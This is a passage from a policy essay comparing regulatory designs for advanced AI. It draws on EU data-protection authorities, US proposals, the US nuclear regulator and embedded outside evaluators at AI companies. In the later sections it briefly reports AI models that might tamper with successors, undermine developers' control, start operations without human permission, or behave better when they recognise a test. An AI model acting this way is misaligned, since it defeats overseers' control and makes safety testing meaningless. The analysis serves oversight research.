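In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that governments appoint data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities for AI used by police, border guards and courts, and consider them for most other high-risk uses that affect people's rights. It also wanted them to be the single point of contact for the public and other countries. These authorities were already independent and had experience with complaints, and several were investigating AI companies. But they struggled with their existing duties, and the proposal would have given them more work. They also had few people who could test a product for physical safety.

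Most governments chose differently. Wiewiórowski has confirmed that the EDPB itself has no role in enforcing the AI Act. It can influence enforcement only indirectly, for example through joint guidelines with the Commission on how the Act and the GDPR interact.

Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws, which 315 bodies enforce under 597 overlapping mandates. Because the system is so complex, they want the EU to reorganise enforcement in two steps. Zenner advises Axel Voss in the European Parliament, but the proposal is a personal one.

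The EU would begin in 2027 with a cooperation forum for its existing networks of regulators, including those for data protection, AI, online platforms, cybersecurity and competition. The EDPS would supply the secretariat, and the Commission would chair without a vote. The model is Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for data protection, communications, competition and financial conduct. According to Andrews, the British forum's chief executive, Kate Jones, has said that people come to AI governance with either a human rights or an economic view and that neither view should have a monopoly.

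A forum is cheap and would help with cases like the one in Kraków, but it cannot make any member act, as Zenner and Koomen admit. The British forum also leaves out the country's main body for testing advanced models, the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. When the government gave the institute that name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain thus clearly separates safety from rights, but the institute has no enforcement powers and is not independent.

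For the budget period from 2028 to 2034, Zenner and Koomen propose a Digital Enforcement Agency with the power to investigate and fine the largest online services and the developers of general-purpose models. The agency would take enforcement away from officials who also negotiate with Washington. They would create it by converting an existing body that runs health and digital funding programmes, partly because nobody has much interest in defending that body as it is.

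Some of their evidence is weak. They repeat noyb's flawed figure of 99.93% for Irish complaints. They also write that Ireland had never completed an inquiry into Google, which was no longer true by the end of the month they published the article. Their argument about the Commission's conflicting interests doesn't depend on either claim.

The larger obstacle is legal. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body, but not wide discretion to make policy. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell looks very much like an exercise of such discretion, because it requires weighing an uncertain catastrophe against lost income, research and free expression.

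The Court has since allowed agencies more discretion. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The law had set precise conditions. The regulator could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to review each ban at least every three months. Legislators could draft a similar power to suspend an AI model, with a list of dangerous capabilities and a time limit.

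An AI agency could also follow the EU's procedure for large failing banks. The Single Resolution Board decides what to do with the bank, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse the discretionary parts of the plan or object to them. When Banco Popular failed in June 2017, the Commission endorsed the plan the same morning. The Court ruled in 2024 that this endorsement makes the plan binding, so people who want to challenge it must sue the Commission, not the board. An AI agency on this model could act quickly, and the Commission could no longer quietly block a decision by failing to act on it. The Commission could still object for reasons of trade, but only in writing and within a day.

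An AI agency would probably find it hard to claim the independence of a data protection authority, because the EU treaties require independent control of data protection and contain no comparable requirement for AI safety.

### Voluntary promises or a new department in the United States

The United States currently relies on voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

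The accord was quick to adopt because Congress did not have to pass anything. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the president decides how seriously to treat a broken promise. Someone harmed by a model can't sue the government for failing to enforce a voluntary commitment. If safety conflicts with civil liberties, the companies and the White House will decide between themselves which prevails.

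In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. A department would have legal powers and a budget, and people could challenge its decisions in court. But it would not be independent, because the president can dismiss the head of any department. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could do little to change that for a body with strong enforcement powers.

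The Schatz-Warner bill, which would create an AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce, falls between the two. Companies would face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. That is about $91 million a year for one continuing violation, a lot for a start-up but not for the largest developers. All three arrangements put the president or the president's appointees in charge, so protection against the government's own use of AI would have to come mainly from the courts and Congress.

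### The case for one body and the case for several

Supporters of a single body first point to the shortage of experts. Poland's digital ministry warned that several regulators would bid against each other for the same few specialists. An engineer who can uncover a model's hidden behaviour can also look for bias, so one team can do both safety and rights work.

A single regulator also gives people one place to complain and companies one set of instructions. If the work were split, a safety agency might order a developer to scan conversations and a privacy authority might then forbid it. The developer would have to break one of the orders, and users would not know which one protected them. A single regulator has to choose, give reasons and defend its choice in court. If it does this openly, the public gets a clearer account of the trade-off than two agencies would provide by issuing conflicting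 orders.

The case for several bodies is that a single one can also decide in private, as the ICO did in the Afghan case, when no other regulator had the job of asking why. Europol's supervisor at least forced politicians to override it in public. Several bodies are also harder to disable, because a government that underfunds one or fills it with allies still has to deal with the rest, and a company has to persuade all of them.

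Separation helps less with other failures. It would not have shortened TikTok's appeals or sped up Google's fine. It also spreads scarce staff more thinly, which has already hurt small authorities such as Portugal's. Carrigan, writing about American regulators, also warns against splitting tasks that depend heavily on each other.

A government could have several regulators share engineers but keep their decision-makers separate, since the arguments for one body are mostly about the people who test models and the arguments for several are mostly about the people who make decisions. Ireland has planned a similar system, in which its 13 authorities keep their powers and a new national AI office is meant to give them technical expertise, coordinate their work and deal with the EU. The office would have no enforcement powers of its own.

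For advanced models, this would mean a shared testing laboratory that serves a safety regulator and a rights regulator, each with its own decision-making power, budget and legal protection. The arrangement would probably be weakest when both regulators needed the laboratory at once. In the week after a cyberattack, for example, the safety regulator would want every engineer, and the test of a biased benefits system would wait. The law would have to reserve part of the laboratory's time for each regulator and let the rights regulator publish any refusal to run a test it had requested.

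## How far the record carries over to advanced AI

Most of the advice so far, including the case for a shared testing laboratory, relies on the record of regulators that have never had to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. Their work differs from an AI regulator's in at least six ways, most of which make the AI regulator's job harder.

### How the two jobs differ

| | Data protection | Advanced AI | Effect on an AI regulator |
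|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations supervised | Millions | Perhaps 5 to 15 developers | Easier, because it can know each company well |
| Timing | Mostly after a complaint | Before release or earlier | Harder, because there is no victim yet to raise the alarm |
| Harm | A correction or payment can often repair it | Some of it would be permanent | Harder, because a late decision may be worthless |
| Evidence | Mostly documents that a lawyer can read | Tests that few people can run | Harder, because the companies employ most of the experts |
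| Political stakes | Compliance costs and some trade disputes | Economic growth and military strength | Harder, because ministers have more reason to interfere |
| National security | Mostly outside the authority's powers | Central to the work | Mixed, because the government wants safety but may resist scrutiny of its own AI |

An AI regulator's main advantage is that it would oversee few companies. A data protection authority can't learn how every shop and hospital handles data, but a team of five could follow one AI developer all year. But the team would deal with the same few engineers and lawyers every week, and might come to see problems the way they do.

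Checking a model just before release may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. While only the company's staff are using a model, it could also try to tamper with its successor. Because some of the harm would be permanent, the regulator has to act on weaker evidence than a data protection authority would need, so it will sometimes stop a harmless model.

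An AI safety regulator will also find it hard to learn from results. A data protection authority closes thousands of cases a year and can see fairly soon whether a new approach works. Suppose a good safety regulator keeps the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% a year, while a poor one lets it reach 4%. Over ten years, the good one has an 82% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the poor one has a 66% chance. Someone who initially thought their regulator was equally likely to be good or poor should be only 55% sure it is good after ten years without a catastrophe. Parliament would therefore have to judge the regulator by its tests, staff and handling of near misses.

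The AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A combined regulator under similar rules could not oversee some of the uses that most threaten people's liberties, such as secret services' watch lists, yet its safety staff would need those same services' help.

### The US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does work much closer to the safety half of an AI regulator's job. It supervises a fairly small number of power companies and tries to prevent rare accidents.

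From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it was too easy on the reactors it wanted built, and Congress abolished it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another new agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

The split did not change habits immediately, partly because many of the NRC's staff came from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. A government that separates AI safety from AI promotion should expect the same delay, especially if it moves existing officials into the new body.

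The NRC has far more staff than any AI regulator. It had roughly 2,800 employees at the start of 2025, or about 30 for each of the country's 94 power reactors, although some employees worked on fuel, waste and medical materials. The AI Office's two enforcement units have about five people for each company likely to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

The NRC gets most of its budget of about $1 billion a year from fees on the companies it regulates. This protects taxpayers more than the regulator, because Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend. After several plants closed in the 2010s, Congress also capped the annual fee for each reactor. An AI regulator funded by fees from a dozen developers would probably face demands for a cap as soon as one of them left the market.

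Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two per site. They work there every day, can go wherever they need to, and must move on after some years so that they don't become too close to the plant's managers. AI regulators could easily copy this idea because there are so few developers.

But having inspectors on site does not guarantee safety. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the NRC then let it run about six weeks past that deadline. The check led to the discovery that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to limit the owner's costs. Even with only one mission, the NRC gave the company's finances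 a lot of weight.

### Pressure on the NRC since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. There was a good case for this, because the NRC's reviews were slow and expensive, and building fewer reactors may mean more pollution from coal and gas.

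President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to revise its rules. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The law allowed removal only for cause, but that protection has probably had no force since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

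The order is now changing a large part of the NRC's work. In a letter dated 18 September 2026, posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), legislators counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the revision. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead. The legislators supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had examined the combined effect of so many changes. They also asked how much of the cost hospitals and other users of nuclear materials would pay through their annual fees.

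In November the NRC narrowed the role of its independent safety committee, which will concentrate on new designs and the most important safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the NRC's announcement, in which the committee's chairman supports the change. Not repeating a full review for every copy of a familiar reactor seems sensible, but a committee is more useful as a check if it can examine what the agency considers routine.

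Another new rule, the first major reactor rule to come out of the order, lets licence applicants use test data from reactor programmes run by the Departments of Energy and War, Newsroom America reported in October. The Department of Energy inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power, so the safety regulator will rely partly on evidence from the promoter. Using existing data avoids repeating expensive tests, and NRC staff can still question the results.

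The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy at a conference in June while arguing that regulators had to license reactors faster to meet the demand for power. The headline *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) comes from Nieh's defence.

None of this shows that any reactor has become less safe, and some of the reforms were probably overdue. But the NRC has no second regulatory duty that could explain its loss of independence. Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974, and half a century later politicians gave the NRC back much of the promotional role through a mission statement, an executive order and a dismissal. A separate AI safety agency would be just as exposed to political pressure, probably sooner, because governments want AI at least as much as they want reactors.

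Having one agency both promote an industry and oversee its safety doesn't work well. Japan's former nuclear safety agency did both, and critics blamed this dual role after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, according to a book review from the Cato Institute. The American experience suggests that separating the two jobs is necessary but has to be defended again whenever the government changes its mind about the industry.

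### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The government employs and trains nuclear inspectors, but most of the people who can test an advanced AI model work for its developer or for a few small organisations. If developers give those organisations access to their models, a regulator might be able to rely on experts it can't hire.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving internal access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).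 Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls within them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that they can't check its conclusions.

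Anthropic had restricted METR's publications less when METR had less access. Under the older terms for a review of a risk report from August, the company could veto publication or redact any part, but it did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Deeper access gives an evaluator more material that it can't publish, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

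Outside evaluators can still have an effect. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the November assessment raised concerns about how close companies are to AI that can build better AI by itself. Some people in the field have called for new regulation of that practice.

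OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms are narrower:

- Apollo has six people there for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.
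- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run.
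- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The restriction on internal models is probably the most serious, since the Hugging Face break-in began inside a company's test environment. Conversations with staff are another weak point. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

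Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz takes a reasonable middle position. He welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

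Until at least early October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic still has a right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before. Trade secrets are a legitimate worry, since an evaluator who has seen one company's methods may later work inside a competitor. But a company can also cite trade secrets as a respectable reason to hide an embarrassing result.

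METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing. METR still needs the companies' goodwill, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly acknowledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and METR had given each the option to withdraw without telling anyone. METR's wish to keep good relationships also affected its judgement about which redactions to resist, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. The report nevertheless found that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, a finding that no data protection authority could have produced.

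Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners report to a government body with power over the bank, and the comparison leaves out this most important fact about them. The bank can't choose its examiners or remove passages from what their superiors read.

An AI law could let the regulator choose the evaluator and the question, and require the evaluator to send the regulator the full report, with redactions only in the public version. Under a similar arrangement in OpenAI's pilot, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR already gives technical help to the AI Office. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

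This would narrow the expertise gap only on safety. The four OpenAI assessments cover misbehaving models and the systems for catching them, and none checks whether a model treats job applicants or benefit claimants fairly. Borrowed experts would therefore strengthen a combined regulator's safety work, but it would still have to find its own experts on rights. The regulator could correct this by paying for embedded tests of discrimination and privacy, which companies have less reason to volunteer for.

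### Are data protection authorities the wrong comparison?

A critic could argue that data protection authorities are the wrong comparison. They police millions of ordinary organisations, mostly acting after fairly small harms have occurred, under a law that makes them answer everyone who complains. Their backlogs and slow cross-border cases may come from the design of the GDPR, in which case they are weak evidence about a body that supervises a dozen companies. Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and medicines would be better comparisons, because they approve dangerous products before anyone uses them.

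The critic is right about much of the safety work. The NRC's staff is a better guide than Ireland's complaints teams to how many testers an AI regulator needs. But none of the agencies the critic suggests as alternatives also has to protect civil liberties.

Some of the record also applies directly, not just by analogy, because an AI regulator would face many of the same companies, partly in the same courts. We can predict that Google would challenge an expensive order about one of its models without first settling which past cases AI regulation most resembles.

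Comparing the two kinds of regulator also helps identify the causes of their problems. Data protection authorities and the NRC differ in size, country, legal system and the harm they try to prevent, so a problem that appears in both probably doesn't come from the GDPR. Political pressure through appointments and new laws is one such problem. An overload of complaints from individuals is prominent only in data protection, so it probably depends on the legal duty to handle complaints.

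An advanced AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which a reactor can't do. Neither record covers this problem, so regulators will have to learn how to deal with it from the people who now test models.

### Which findings carry over

| Earlier finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can weaken a regulator through appointments, budgets and new laws | Likely | The NRC has faced the same pressure, and governments have more at stake in AI |
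| Complaints crowd out investigations that nobody requested | Likely, if the regulator must answer every complaint | A few developers can have a billion users between them |
| Regulators struggle to hire technical staff | Likely | AI companies pay more, and outside evaluators help mainly with safety |
| Companies use appeals to delay orders and fines | Likely | Many of the companies are the same, and an order could cost them more |
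| Secrecy hides a regulator's failure to act | Likely | More of the evidence is classified or commercially confidential |
| One country's authority holds up cases for all of Europe | Likely to weaken | The EU has put advanced models under one central office, though that office could be slow too |
| Companies often change their conduct before they pay a fine | Likely to weaken | Withdrawing a model costs far more than rewriting a privacy notice |
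| A regulator can block a product within days | Uncertain | An order can close a website but can't recall published weights, and a court may suspend it |
| A regulator neglects whichever duty has not failed recently | Uncertain | No regulator has held these two duties for long |

When the AI Office first restricts a model and the developer asks the EU courts to suspend the order, the case could resolve much of the uncertainty about emergency orders.

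The finding about neglected duties will take longer to test, and it matters most to the choice between one body and several. Carrigan's later book on American regulators covers 144 agencies. According to the Cato Institute's review, those that combined regulation with other work scored on average 32% lower than other regulators. That figure probably overstates the danger of a combined AI regulator, because neither protecting safety nor protecting civil liberties would give it a stake in the industry's growth.
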